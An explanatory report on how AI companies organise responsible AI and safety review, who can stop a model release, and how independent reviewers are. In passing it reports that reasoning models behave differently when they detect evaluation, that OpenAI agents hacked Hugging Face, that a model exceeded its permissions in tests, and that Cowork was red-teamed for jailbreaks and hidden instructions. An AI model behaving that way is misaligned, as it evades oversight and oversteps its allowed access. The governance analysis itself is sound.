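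A model that does well enough in the screening gets a deeper assessment of the dangerous capabilities. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by training it further on the task or connecting it to useful tools, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. They also record their assumptions and any doubts about the method. Under the framework, Microsoft experts who are independent of the team that developed the model decide whether to involve outside evaluators.

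Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in autumn 2025, describes how testing changed the product. Testers first ran the model without filters, and it produced a limited number of harmful images. They then switched the filters on, tried prompts designed to get round them, added detectors where they found gaps, and used a public benchmark. In a final review, they found that the model might draw children when the prompt didn't ask for them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, which also made it block some harmless pictures.

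The team gave up some usefulness for safety, which it would not have done if the test had been for show. But the account is Microsoft's own and gives no failure rates for any of the steps.

Even careful testing can make a product look safer than it is. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Another group at the company found serious weaknesses in common red-teaming measures and in using one AI system to grade another. An executive who commissions tests therefore has to ask both whether the product passed and which risks a pass would rule out.

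### Advising on release and handling incidents

Advice on whether to release a model goes to the decision-maker as a recommendation. For a frontier model, Microsoft's staff must argue that safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely.

The advice often covers how to release a product as well as whether to release it. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, needed a sensitive-use review because it can act on its own. Its developers made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original instructions. They opened it to an early group of customers in late March 2026 and released it generally in June. Copilot Health's developers first released it in May to selected adults in the United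 States, the same population they had studied in their user research.

Reviewers who first see a product after the company has fixed its launch date can do little more than suggest warnings and settings. The Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 that should help, because it advises teams on capabilities such as memory and computer use before any formal policy covers them. Comparing the date reviewers first saw a product with its launch date would show whether they saw it in time.

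After release, the important documents are incident records and the changes that follow from them. Reports of problems go to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which is separate from Crampton's office. Microsoft counted more than 11,000 submissions to the centre in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft has written playbooks for 13 kinds of incident, and staff rehearse them in exercises.

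In one case, outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to reach files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log, which records what users and administrators do. A second logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million entries to find out who might have been affected. It found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. The work was substantial, but Microsoft investigated itself and had relied on outsiders to find the problem.

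A company can also make its incident figures look better by narrowing what counts as a problem. Microsoft used its own severity guide to class 28% of its 2025 cases as "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4% as "not a safety harm". Many of these decisions may be right, since researchers often report behaviour that a company never meant to prevent. But outsiders can't judge them without seeing a sample of the rejected cases.

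### Publishing reports and dealing with regulators

Besides its annual transparency report, Microsoft publishes cards that explain what a model or product is for, where it fails and what safeguards it has. Microsoft issued 20 cards for applications and platforms between January 2026 and the annual report. Staff can easily fill in these cards with wording that would fit any product. A useful card names tasks that customers should not give the system.

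A report is worth comparing with the document it summarises. In its transparency report, Microsoft writes that the 2026 update to its frontier framework "clarifies how Microsoft tracks" capabilities such as loss of control and manipulation. The framework's change log lists those two capabilities as additions, and the appendix has no thresholds for them. Someone who read only the summary could easily think the work was further along.

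The framework also commits Microsoft to publishing any material revision within 30 days of adopting it, so outsiders can at least follow changes to the rules.

The job includes dealing with regulators through legal filings, responses to consultations and agreements on testing. For MAI-Image-1, Microsoft published a model card and a summary of the training data under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also has agreements that let specialists from the American and British governments' AI testing institutes examine its models. Officials can learn little from a filing even when it satisfies the law, but government testers may find something the company did not expect.

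Amanda Craig Deckard, who leads the public policy team in Crampton's office, has a law degree and previously led the company's cybersecurity policy work, according to Microsoft.

The policy team's work can also affect testing, though less obviously. Under its framework, Microsoft screens any model covered by frontier AI laws, such as those of the European Union, California and New York. It also screens models it has retrained using more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If a legislature narrowed the legal definition, Microsoft could screen fewer models without changing its policy. The office that governs responsible AI also takes part in the debate about new laws, so officials should ask how any definition it proposes would affect the company's testing.

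### Crampton's office and the groups around it

Crampton set up the Office of Responsible AI and became Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer. She had been lead counsel to the Aether Committee, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*. Her office defines and governs the company's approach to responsible AI, runs the sensitive-use reviews, and contributes to discussions of new laws and standards.

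Other people do much of the remaining work. FOSI, the online safety institute, records that Mike Jackson's team handles AI governance and legal work and protects people from harmful and illegal online content. Sarah Bird runs a team of engineers, researchers, linguists and policy specialists, according to EIN Presswire's *Responsible AI at Scale*, a press release for a podcast. The University of Washington Information School, where Steph Ballard earned her doctorate, reports in *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) that she is director of responsible AI practice and helps write baseline security requirements for the teams that build AI.

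Senior executives oversee the programme through a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, and its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Responsible AI staff also regularly brief the board's environmental, social and public policy committee.

This arrangement puts people who know the rules in every division, which a central office could not do. It also makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. A faulty product may have passed through a product team, a champion, the red team, a lawyer and Crampton's office, and each may have done its part properly.

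Suleyman's division builds the frontier models, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist, as Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported. The division has its own vice president of responsible AI, who presumably works under rules that Crampton's office maintains, since the Standard applies across Microsoft. The division has also built its own platform for safety tests, which supported the launch of its second image model. Anyone assessing the vice president's appointment should find out which of the eight duties the division carries out itself and which it leaves to the central office.

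Crampton has a limited role in managing catastrophic risk. She reviews changes to the frontier framework before Microsoft adopts them. The "Executive Officers" responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deploying a frontier model. Microsoft does not name these people in the framework, so Crampton may or may not be one of them.

### Titles across the labs

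Other companies divide the work differently. OpenAI keeps preparedness, its work on severe risks, apart from its dealings with governments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, came from a law firm and had been chief of staff to California's governor. In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, told Axios that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures and expected to work on both frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

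Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, whose title comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, holds a different post. According to Anthropic, he is a former California Supreme Court justice who has also worked in the White House.

In the table, a dash means "not researched" and is no sign that a company keeps the information secret.

| Company and title | Holder | Background | Manager | Duties | Frontier safety included? |
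|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, chief responsible AI officer | Natasha Crampton | Law | Not found | Internal standard, sensitive-use reviews, public policy | In part: reviews changes to the framework |
| Microsoft, head of AI governance and AI legal | Mike Jackson | Law and compliance | Not found | Legal work, online safety | – |
| Microsoft AI, vice president of responsible AI | – | – | – | Governance of the division's products | – |
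| Google DeepMind, vice president of frontier AI global affairs | Tom Lue | Law | – | Legal, public policy, frontier safety and governance | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, vice president of responsibility | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Technical work and product management | – | Severe risks from models, users' mental health | Yes |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | – | – | – | – | – |
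| OpenAI, vice president of global policy | Ann O'Leary | Law and government | – | Policy worldwide | – |
| OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | Policy research and government | – | Frontier AI policy, internal governance | In part: policy and governance |
| Anthropic, responsible scaling officer | – | – | – | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes |
| Anthropic, head of global affairs | Tino Cuéllar | Law and government | – | – | – |
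| Meta, Amazon and xAI, equivalent posts | – | – | – | – | – |

At Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer helps write the rules on catastrophic risk, while specialists test the models and unnamed executives decide. This fits fairly well with what one might expect, that responsible AI executives deal with everyday harms and leave catastrophic risk to research and security leaders. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the posts that clearly cover catastrophic risk have separate titles, "preparedness" and "responsible scaling".

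Google DeepMind doesn't fit this pattern, because Tom Lue, a lawyer, also runs its frontier safety and governance team. He is therefore much closer to the decision about whether a model is too dangerous to release than someone who only edits the rules, though running the team doesn't necessarily mean he makes that decision. There are too few of these posts to call any one arrangement usual.

Job advertisements can describe a role more precisely than titles do. OpenAI's advertisement for the head of preparedness was mainly about dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft AI's advertisement for a director was about Copilot, but either company could call the person it hired a leader in AI safety in a press release.

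The safest assumption is that a responsible AI post does not cover catastrophic risk until the company produces a document that gives the holder a role in managing that risk. The document should specify whether the holder writes the thresholds, chooses the testers, signs the risk rating or only receives the result.

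## Who can stop a release

A document may give an executive a role in managing risk without specifying what happens when that executive objects to a release. Someone more senior may listen, disagree and launch the product anyway. A veto is the power to stop a release without first persuading the executive who wants it. A chief responsible AI officer may or may not have that power.

### Four strengths of authority

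Suppose a newspaper's lawyer thinks a story is libellous and the editor wants to print it. The lawyer could have any of four strengths of authority:

- Advice: the editor can ask for her opinion, or can print the story without asking.
- Mandatory review: the editor can't print the story until she has read it and given an opinion, but can then ignore the opinion.
- A veto that a superior can overrule: the printers won't accept the page without her signature. If she refuses to sign, the editor has to ask the publisher to overrule her.
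- A veto that only the board can overrule: the publisher can't order the printers to go ahead either, and has to take the matter to the directors.

A reviewer has a veto if her objection alone blocks a release until somebody overrules her. If she can only give advice or conduct a mandatory review, the product still launches on schedule unless someone else acts on her objection.

Mandatory review is useful even without a veto, because it slows a release and leaves a written warning that an executive would find awkward to explain after an accident. A superior who overrules a veto also takes personal responsibility for the launch. A veto that only the board can overrule is stronger, because it takes the final decision away from the managers who planned the launch.

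The strongest authority to stop a release isn't always the best. Directors meet a few times a year and can't examine every small product change. A reviewer whom nobody can easily overrule may also block useful products, because she would share the blame for an accident but get little credit for a success. A company could sensibly give its reviewers only an advisory role on small features and a board-backed veto on frontier models. An outsider therefore needs to find out which authority applies to the risk in question.

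### Finding the answer in public documents

A company's frontier safety framework or internal standard is a better guide to who can stop a release than the announcement of an appointment. Its governance section usually has a sentence about the final decision. Whoever "decides" or "approves" has the authority, and people who "advise", "recommend" or "provide guidance" do not, however senior they are. OpenAI, for example, summarises its process by saying that guidance from its safety group goes to leadership "for final decisions".

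It also matters whether leaders can decide without hearing from the reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company staff, reviews each release that the framework covers. But the company's leadership can also make decisions without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore can't delay a launch by taking its time, and when the leaders are in a hurry its role may be only advisory.

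A veto that covers only new models cannot stop a new use of an existing one. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only its own staff use them), and to significant changes in how it offers an existing model. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group makes the final decision. This gives the group real power, but only over whether a review takes place.

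The law has made some of these documents more dependable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their internal governance and follow what they publish, and the state can seek a fine if they don't. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices fit such laws. OpenAI called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so readers need both.

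The last thing to check is whether the company's framework mentions the executive's own title. Natasha Crampton's appears once in the governance section of Microsoft's frontier framework, which gives her the job of reviewing changes to the rules. OpenAI's appendix on decision-making assigns duties to the advisory group, the leader of the safety organisation, the chief executive and the board, but doesn't mention a head of preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, who holds that post, may well sit on the advisory group or even chair it, and a journalist could ask whether he does.

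When a company has published nothing about who can stop a release, it is safest to assume that the executive can only advise. She may have more influence because the chief executive trusts her judgement, but she could lose it as soon as that chief executive leaves.

### How a product gets through review at Microsoft

Copilot Cowork, the email and calendar agent, shows what happens when the Office of Responsible AI reviews a sensitive use.

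Microsoft reports that the reviewers worked with its AI Red Team to list the main dangers. These included harmful content, inaccuracy, "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's rules), and instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for the agent to find. The product team then ran tests designed for Cowork and added safeguards. For instance, Cowork refuses to judge an individual employee's performance and warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these dangers, but doesn't specify what it compared Cowork with.

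Microsoft doesn't say who gave the final approval for Cowork, or what would have happened if the Office of Responsible AI had objected. It describes the office's role in such cases as oversight and guidance. Microsoft's account is good evidence that review is mandatory, at least for products whose teams answer the screening questions accurately, but not that the office can block a release.

Crampton's office does have a less visible power to block some deployments. It defines Microsoft's restricted uses and updates the list from time to time, according to Microsoft's 2025 report to the G7 scheme. The new Deployer Chapter of the company's Responsible AI Standard bars Microsoft from deploying another company's AI application for a restricted use. The office could therefore rule out a whole class of these applications by adding a category, without having to argue each case. For AI that Microsoft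 develops itself, a restricted use may bring limits short of a ban.

The "Executive Officers" or their delegates make the final decision on frontier models. American listed companies name their executive officers in their annual reports, but a delegate could be someone not named there. The vice president of responsible AI at Microsoft AI could be a delegate, which would make the post far more powerful than its title suggests.

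These officers must also judge whether the staff who recommended a release tried in good faith to find out everything the model can do. Microsoft promises that if it identifies a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause both development and deployment until it can. That is a strong promise, but Microsoft doesn't say who decides when a risk has reached that point. If the officers who approve releases also make that decision, the promise adds little to their existing power to refuse a release.

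### Ten reviews per working day

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. That is nearly two sensitive-use reviews and about ten generative AI reviews per working day, assuming about 250 working days a year.

Whether ten reviews a day is hasty depends on how many people do them. If each review took one person a full day, ten reviewers could manage the load, and if each took a week, fifty could. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023, although most presumably had other duties. Many of the 2,500 cases were probably minor features that needed only an hour, and a few may have needed months. The median and longest review times would show much more about how thorough the reviews were than the total number of cases does.

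Microsoft's wording is a better reason for caution. Its report calls these 2,500 cases "pre-release reviews" in one place, and in another says that teams submitted them "to receive guidance from experts". Teams can ignore guidance, so these reviews may not have been release gates, meaning reviews that a model or product must pass before the company makes it available.

The sensitive-use reviews look more substantial. The team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other partly autonomous AI. Nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. The team therefore looks at contracts as well as new products, which matters because general-purpose models are often put to dangerous uses through contracts.

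In its chapter on releases, Microsoft doesn't say how many of these launches it refused, delayed or changed, though the case studies do describe changes. During the sensitive-use review of Copilot Health, staff worried that the service might answer before it had enough information. A user who asks about a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions and to draw on credible medical sources. But Microsoft doesn't separate what the reviewers demanded from what the product team would have done anyway.

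Figures on how often reviewers objected and how often the product launched anyway would be more useful than a count of refusals alone. A count of zero could mean that the reviewers were powerless or that teams dropped their worst ideas before submitting them. If reviewers objected forty times and no team went ahead regardless, they would have something close to a veto in practice, whatever the written rules. If they never objected, nobody would know how much authority they had. Microsoft must already have most of this information, since it records its reviews centrally, and it could publish the totals without naming products.

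### Decision chains for frontier models

The table compares four companies' written rules for frontier models. The dates matter because companies revise these rules often and usually publicize changes to governance details less than they publicize the headline promises.

| Company and text | Who reviews | Who decides | What the board can do | Strength of the reviewers' authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
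| Microsoft, February 2026 | Staff who prepare a recommendation | "Executive Officers" or their delegates | Oversee the process | Mandatory review |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Reverse the decision | Mandatory review at most |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams and the responsible scaling officer | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Learn of the decision before release | Probably a veto for the officer |
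| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | One or more internal councils | The same councils | Not stated | Probably a veto that a superior can overrule |

At OpenAI, staff test a model and send the advisory group a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs more study. If it has crossed one, the group reviews a Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone he has designated, who decides whether to release the model and may accept the remaining risk.

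The same leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. OpenAI also promises that the group will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A group that depends on the chief executive for reappointment and has instructions to avoid disruption is unlikely to object without a strong reason. Still, the arrangement has the advantage that one identifiable person answers for each release, and a committee can't avoid responsibility by asking for another study. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with some exceptions for sensitive material, which would make it hard for the chief executive to overrule the group in complete secrecy.

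The board is the main check on the chief executive. Under the framework, its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Sam Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 but left in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees major model releases. OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California were firmer, because they gave the committee authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter that November whether the committee had ever stopped a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

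The committee has the strongest documented power in any of these chains, but its members are directors, and OpenAI's safety staff have no comparable power. The committee's power also depends on what reaches it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of the company's practice published on 18 November, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It then says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. "May be" could be loose drafting, but a director should ask which determinations the group no longer reviews.

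Anthropic is the only one of the four to give a named safety post a share in the final decision. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether safeguards were sufficient. If both had to agree, the officer had a veto, but the policy had no clear rule for disagreements between them. Before a release, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. This notice gave the directors a chance to intervene but didn't let the trust block the release.

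This post's authority depends partly on who holds it. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a newly hired policy specialist can, but also has more to gain from the company's growth. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped its pledge to pause, so anyone judging the post today should check whether the new version still requires the joint decision and the advance notice.

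Google DeepMind relies on councils to review releases. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a dangerous capability could become generally available only after an appropriate governance body had judged the case for its safety adequate. As worded, this allowed a council to block general release. But the framework listed three possible councils, joined by "and/or", and did not specify who could overrule them. In 2025 the company's website named its chief operating officer and its vice president of responsibility as co-chairs of one of the three, the Responsibility and Safety Council. The responsible AI executive therefore had a real role in the process, but shared the chair with the executive in charge of the company's operations.

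### Bing in India

Written authority to stop a release doesn't help if a product can reach the public without review. One example involves the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review new models before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that Microsoft had begun testing a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch after it learned of the tests.

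Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that small tests of Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The tests in India gave members of the public a model that the board existed to examine. The people running the tests may have thought them too small to count as a release, and companies do need to try products on limited groups. Anyone assessing a release gate should therefore ask whether it covers small tests and what would prevent a team from skipping it. An engineer can build the gate into the launch software, so that no model reaches users until a reviewer records an approval. A rule in a handbook works only if every team remembers it and agrees on what counts as a release.

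Microsoft now releases models in stages, so what a reviewer can stop depends on when the review finishes. MAI-Thinking-1 went to selected customers in a private preview before its public preview in August 2026. A reviewer who finishes before the private preview can still keep the model inside the company. After that, some customers already have access, and the reviewer can only prevent a wider release.

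The Bing case also shows that a board can't reverse decisions it doesn't know about. OpenAI's directors had the right to object to the Indian test, but according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2025 account of Altman's brief dismissal, one of them heard about it from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a frontier lab can stop a release. In August, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its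 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI always needs more computing power, so its willingness to use that much on monitoring is a fairly credible sign of its commitment to safety.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra and began releasing it two days later.

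OpenAI did nothing underhand by rewriting the rules as the model approached the threshold, since it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But the company wrote the standard, judged whether its own product met it and then decided on the release. The strictness of a rule to halt until safeguards are ready depends on who declares them ready, and under the written chain of authority that person is the chief executive or someone he has chosen.

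By contrast, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public release of the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back, which it says it does "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

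The "we" in that explanation doesn't identify who made the decision. Under the written rules, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, unless the board stepped in. The advisory group may have persuaded him not to release, he may have acted before it reported, or Kolter's committee may have made clear it would halt the launch. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, but a candidate for a safety post would want to know, because only some of them suggest that the staff have much influence.

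OpenAI gave up or postponed revenue by holding back the launch, which is better evidence that it cares about safety than any appointment. It also had commercial reasons to wait. An agent that exceeds its permissions is a poor product to sell to businesses, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have been very damaging. The case shows that OpenAI's leaders will stop a launch when safety and self-interest both favor stopping, but not what they would do with a model that customers liked and that endangered other people.

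Outsiders may not learn much more. OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major release, but it makes no such promise for models it holds back. Recruits and regulators would learn more about the advisory group from a short note on who objected and why than from its published list of duties.

### Google's Pentagon agreement

In 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", without specific bans on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and methods of oversight, which he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). He reports that experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,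 who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, and the senior staff never replied.

A few weeks later, Google signed the agreement. Turner writes that he learned of it at 11:45 one night from a Signal group chat because the company never announced it internally. He left on 9 June 2026.

Turner's article gives only his side and includes no reply from Google. Google may have considered his ideas and rejected them without telling him, and large companies ignore many unsolicited proposals from staff, including good ones. He also relies on press reports when he claims that Google accepted fewer restrictions than OpenAI did. Google's public defence of working with governments dates back to the 2025 post in which Hassabis and James Manyika explained why it had dropped its pledge on weapons. Turner adds that Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's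 changed about our principles", which Turner finds impossible to reconcile with dropping the pledge.

Turner had less than advisory authority, since nobody had a duty to answer him. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the agreement, according to Fortune (2026), and had no more success, which is roughly what one would expect of people with no formal role in the decision. The case is more informative about the executives who did have one. Hassabis told his biographer that he had wanted a seat at the table so that he could help decide safety questions. Turner replies that the seat produced no binding restriction in the contract, though he grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

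Turner thought his colleague Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had an effective veto because the company could not afford to lose him. He urged Dean to threaten to resign. Dean had publicly opposed the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat. Dean has since left Google, though nothing public connects his departure with the agreement. Outsiders cannot easily count on a veto that depends on one person's willingness to resign, and that person can use it only once.

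A company can refuse such terms, but doing so can hurt its business. Fortune reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts and that only Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that Anthropic was challenging in court. With that much at stake, the most senior people at each company were likely to make the decision themselves, whatever title the head of responsible AI held.

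The agreement also shows why the scope of a review matters as much as its strength. Google released no new model when it signed, so a review required only for new models might never have taken place. Microsoft's sensitive-use process is better designed in this respect because it covers systems built for individual customers. However, Microsoft signed a similar contract, and the published figures don't show whether that contract went through review.

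Turner concludes that the public can't rely on principled individuals, and that binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve would work better. DeepMind once had something like a binding contract. By Hassabis's account, the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. But the founders who negotiated that term went to work for Google, so hardly anyone was in a position to enforce it.

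## Independence, staff and the survival of teams

Whoever enforces a rule about releases must be able to oppose the people who want the release without fear of retaliation. But inside a company, the superiors who may want to overrule her also set her pay and can dismiss her. Banks and privacy offices faced this problem long before AI developers did, and the law gives some of their staff protection that responsible AI executives lack.

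### Five tests of an independent post

Consider an inspector in a car factory who answers to the production manager. He never has to tell her to pass faulty brakes, because she knows that he writes her appraisal and has promised head office 400 cars a day. Five questions show how independent she is, and they work equally well for a responsible AI executive:

- Whom does she answer to, and is that person also responsible for the products she reviews?
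- Who sets her salary, bonus and shares, and do they rise when a product launches on time?
- Who can dismiss her, and does anyone else have to agree?
- Can she speak to the directors without the chief executive in the room?
- Does she have sales or launch targets of her own?

Pay is especially hard to get right at a frontier lab because so much of it comes as shares. An executive with no launch bonus still gets richer when a popular model raises the company's value. Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company released former staff from it.

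Launch targets are easier to find, since companies often put them in job advertisements. Microsoft AI's advert for a responsible AI director, for example, required reviews to meet Copilot's business goals. A deadline for answering, such as two weeks, is harmless if the reviewer can meet it just as well by saying no.

An executive can pass all five tests and still achieve little if she has no staff or if product managers stop inviting her to their meetings. The tests show whether she can object without risking her job, but she also has to learn about a problem in time to object to it.

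### Privacy officers and bank risk officers

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to advise on the law and monitor compliance. Article 38 forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do those tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and must receive the resources the work requires. The officer may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a conflict can arise when those duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data.

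An employer can still dismiss the officer for other reasons. Leistritz, a German company, cited restructuring when it dismissed an officer who also led its legal team. German law allows such a dismissal only for serious cause, and in 2022 the Court of Justice accepted that a country may add this stronger protection. Elsewhere, an officer who lost her job in a reorganisation might have to prove that the company's stated reason was false.

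American bank rules focus on giving the chief risk officer direct access to the board, which makes it hard for a chief executive to keep an unwelcome warning from the directors. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) requires a company that owns banks and has at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least quarterly, and its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes the same double reporting line.

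The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stricter guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC (2023) expects the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of every chief risk executive, and expects these executives to have unrestricted access to the board. No executive from a "front line unit" may oversee the risk staff. Front line units include those that earn revenue, cut costs or provide technology services.

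Under the guidelines, the risk staff should also tell the directors about any significant case in which their assessment differs from the chief executive's, or in which he doesn't follow the bank's own risk rules. This makes telling the board part of a risk executive's job, so she doesn't have to find the courage to go over her manager's head.

Under this definition, a division that builds and sells AI models would be a front line unit. If the vice president of responsible AI at Microsoft AI reports to Suleyman, who runs the division, the post would fail the OCC's test however good their relationship. Natasha Crampton's office is outside the division, so it is more likely to pass. A responsible AI executive who reports to the general counsel could also pass, because the OCC doesn't ordinarily treat a legal department as a front line unit.

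Regulators can also weaken these protections. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The agency argues that the change would give smaller banks more flexibility and let it concentrate on the banks that pose the greatest risk. As of early September 2026, the OCC's (2026) list of final rules for the year did not include the change.

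Good reporting lines also do not guarantee that warnings reach the top. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, although it had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* recounts that the London unit behind the trades had its own chief risk officer and risk structure. It also reports chief executive Jamie Dimon's testimony that the unit had misinformed senior management. Crampton's office could have the same difficulty, because it may depend on the Microsoft AI division's staff for much of what it knows about the division's models.

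### What the AI rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the bank rules. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. The Code describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate:

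- A board committee or another independent body oversees the process.
- Senior executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates.
- A different senior executive supports and monitors that work, including by conducting risk assessments.
- An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate.

Under the Code, the monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development. The Code gives "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as an example of a suitable title. Jared Kaplan would have trouble qualifying because he was already Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its responsible scaling officer. Anthropic could, however, give the monitoring job to someone else or justify a different arrangement. The Code also places the job in top management, so a responsible AI executive several levels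 down wouldn't be senior enough.

Signatories must also provide appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage severe risks. Nobody can test or study a frontier model without computing power. Signatories must describe the access and resources they gave their internal evaluation teams in the report they send to the EU's AI Office about each model. Officials could then notice if a team had too few resources or too little access.

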